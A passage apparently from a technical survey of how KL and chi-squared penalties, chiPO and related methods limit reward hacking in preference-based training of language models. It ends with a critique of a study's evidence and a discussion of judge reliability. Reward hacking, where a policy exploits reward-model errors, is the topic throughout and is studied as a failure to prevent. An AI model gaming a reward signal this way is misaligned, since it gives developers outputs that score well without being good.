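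A policy that always gives the rare bad response has a KL divergence of log 2,000, or 7.6. With β = 0.05 it pays a penalty of 0.38, much less than the reward it appears to gain. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence charges far more:

D_χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ [ C(π) − 1 ], with C(π) = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

For the same policy, C is 2,000 and the penalty is about 50. A policy that always gives the safe response has a C of 2 and a penalty of 0.025.

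C(π) also limits the reward model's average error on responses from π. If e is the root-mean-square error of r̂ on the reference model's responses, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error on responses from π is at most e√C(π). In the example, e is 0.03, so the limit is 0.04 for the safe response and 1.4 for a rare one. The second limit is larger than the whole range of rewards. The χ² penalty thus works as an uncertainty estimate that requires only the reference model's probabilities, not an ensemble.

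The best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about e^(R_max/β) times as likely as before, where R_max is the largest reward. With a χ² penalty added, the limit is roughly 1 + R_max/β. These are the true rewards in the example when the learner optimises the wrong reward model exactly:

| β | KL penalty | KL and χ² penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
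| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

At its best setting the KL penalty alone does nearly as well, losing 0.03 compared with 0.003. The bigger difference is in the range of workable settings. The KL penalty does worse than the reference model at any β below about 0.07, and the combined penalty only below about 0.0005. (Huang, Zhan and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no β rescues the KL penalty.)

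A KL penalty can also fail if the reward model makes extreme errors often enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then get arbitrarily high scores under the penalty while being no more useful than the reference model. The reward models they examined did not seem to make extreme errors that often.

### χPO and what it guarantees

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. χPO, the method of Huang, Zhan and colleagues, changes one function in it. For each comparison with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, it maximises

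log σ( β φ(z⁺) − β φ(z⁻) ), with φ(z) = z + log z

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the ratios π/π_ref for the two responses. DPO uses φ(z) = log z. The extra z produces the χ² penalty, and χPO also clips the difference inside σ to a fixed range.

With probability at least 1 − δ, and for a suitable β, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

ρ(π*) − ρ(π̂) ≲ V_max e^(2R_max) √( C(π*) ln(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here π* is any policy we measure against, n is the number of logged comparisons, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and V_max is a bound on the differences β φ(z) − β φ(z′) between responses. The sign ≲ omits a constant. As with pessimistic value iteration, the data need to cover only one good policy, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered candidate. Since C(π_ref) = 1, the result also implies a form of safe policy improvement over the reference model.

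The margin can be large. The factor e^(2R_max) is about 7 if rewards go up to 1 and about 22,000 if they go up to 5. The best β depends on C(π*), which the user doesn't know. A β chosen without it gives a bound that grows with C(π*) instead of its square root. The proof also assumes that the candidates include the best policy under the combined penalty, and that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no method can give a guarantee of this kind if people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

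They tested χPO on summarisation with a model of one billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a baseline, averaged over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

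At the usual DPO setting (first row), the difference is within the noise. But a badly chosen β or too much training does less damage with χPO, which matters most to someone who cannot test several settings. This is partly because χPO penalises more at the same β. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) likewise found, in four tasks with online training, that results were less sensitive to the weight of a χ² penalty than to that of a KL penalty.

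### Work since 2025

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, moved the χ² penalty from training to inference. The common best-of-N method draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In the example with four responses, best-of-10 earns 0.497 because the rare bad response seldom appears among the ten, but best-of-10,000 earns almost nothing. Their alternative also draws N responses, but accepts them with probabilities chosen so that the output approximates a χ²-penalised policy. Increasing N beyond a certain point then does no harm. They also prove that every method loses at least ¼ e√C on some problem, where C is the coverage of the policy it is compared with.

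*SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to private data and corrupted preference labels. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) narrows the claim against KL. It reports that KL is strictly worse than χ² in the worst case, but that the two differ little when the policy cannot move far from the reference model.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct counterargument in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. They keep the KL penalty, subtract an uncertainty penalty from the learned reward, and prove a guarantee that also requires coverage of only one policy. KL can therefore be enough when combined with a valid uncertainty penalty, but that still requires valid uncertainty estimates. With χ² and similar divergences, their method needs no such estimates. However, they measure success by the reward minus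 the divergence penalty, so their results do not directly show how good the responses are.

Reward hacking may also be avoidable without measuring distance from the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that steering training towards flatter solutions gave better results than a KL penalty. At flatter solutions, small changes to the network have less effect and the reward model tends to be more accurate.

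### "Pessimism's Paradox"

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious offline policy can be a less safe starting point for further training than a less cautious one. They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, by DPO with three values of β. They then trained each version online on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward, and checked the answers against the correct ones.

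Their measure of reward hacking divides the learned reward and the true accuracy by their own starting values and subtracts the second from the first. The damage is the area under this gap over the course of training, counting only the stretches where it is positive:

| β in offline training | Damage | Average disagreement of the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
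| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The proposed explanation is that cautious training makes the policy's responses less varied. Online training then has fewer good alternatives to reinforce and exploits responses that the reward models disagree about.

The study's measurements provide little support for this. Entropy, which measures how varied a policy's choices are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three policies before online training. The derivation in the appendix shows entropy rising with β, although the paper's argument depends on it falling. The most cautious policy's responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other two.

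The damage figures have a more basic problem, which is that the low figure of 31.1 could be an artefact of the starting accuracy. The gap was negative most of the time, and for the least cautious policy it fell as low as −3 million. The formula gives about that number if the measured accuracy started at zero and later reached 36 per cent, because it then divides by a tiny constant. If this happened, almost any correct answer in that run made the gap hugely negative, and those stretches counted as no damage.

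The penalty during online training also grew with β, so the three runs differed in both phases. Sahoo and colleagues report one damage figure per setting, with no margin of error. Three unrelated figures would be in the predicted order by chance one time in six. They acknowledge that the result needs testing on more settings, models and tasks.

If the effect is real, it counts against assuming that a cautious policy stays safe when someone trains it further. It does not count against using fallback to choose a policy for deployment, because the case for fallback concerns the policy that offline training produces, and this experiment measures what happens after a new round of optimisation against different reward models. The online penalty also did not set a fixed limit on how far the policy could move from its starting point, because the penalty's weight shrank as the policy moved away.

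### Where the comparison breaks down

Doctors' existing practice is usually an acceptable fallback, but a reference model may not be. Developers train on preferences because they are dissatisfied with the reference model's responses, which may be unhelpful or harmful. Matching that model is a low standard, and a β large enough to guarantee a match defeats the purpose of the training. Eisenstein and colleagues write that one wants to depart from the reference model whenever an improvement is reasonably certain.

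They also note that the compared responses often come from other models. A policy close to the reference model is then not necessarily close to the data, and the reward model can be wrong even about responses the reference model often gives. The argument for χ² also weakens, because C(π) measures coverage only if the reference model produced the data.

Language models are also harder to evaluate than simulated robots. A simulated robot's return is known, but people or another learned model usually have to judge the quality of an open-ended response. When Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, they found less reward hacking than when they used a separate language model. The larger reward model probably shared some of the errors that the policies had learned to exploit.

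Independent judges do not fully solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to prefer opposite responses. They also prove that random error in a judge cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the reward models it evaluates. Mathematics problems with known answers avoid this problem, but they are a small part of what people ask of an assistant.
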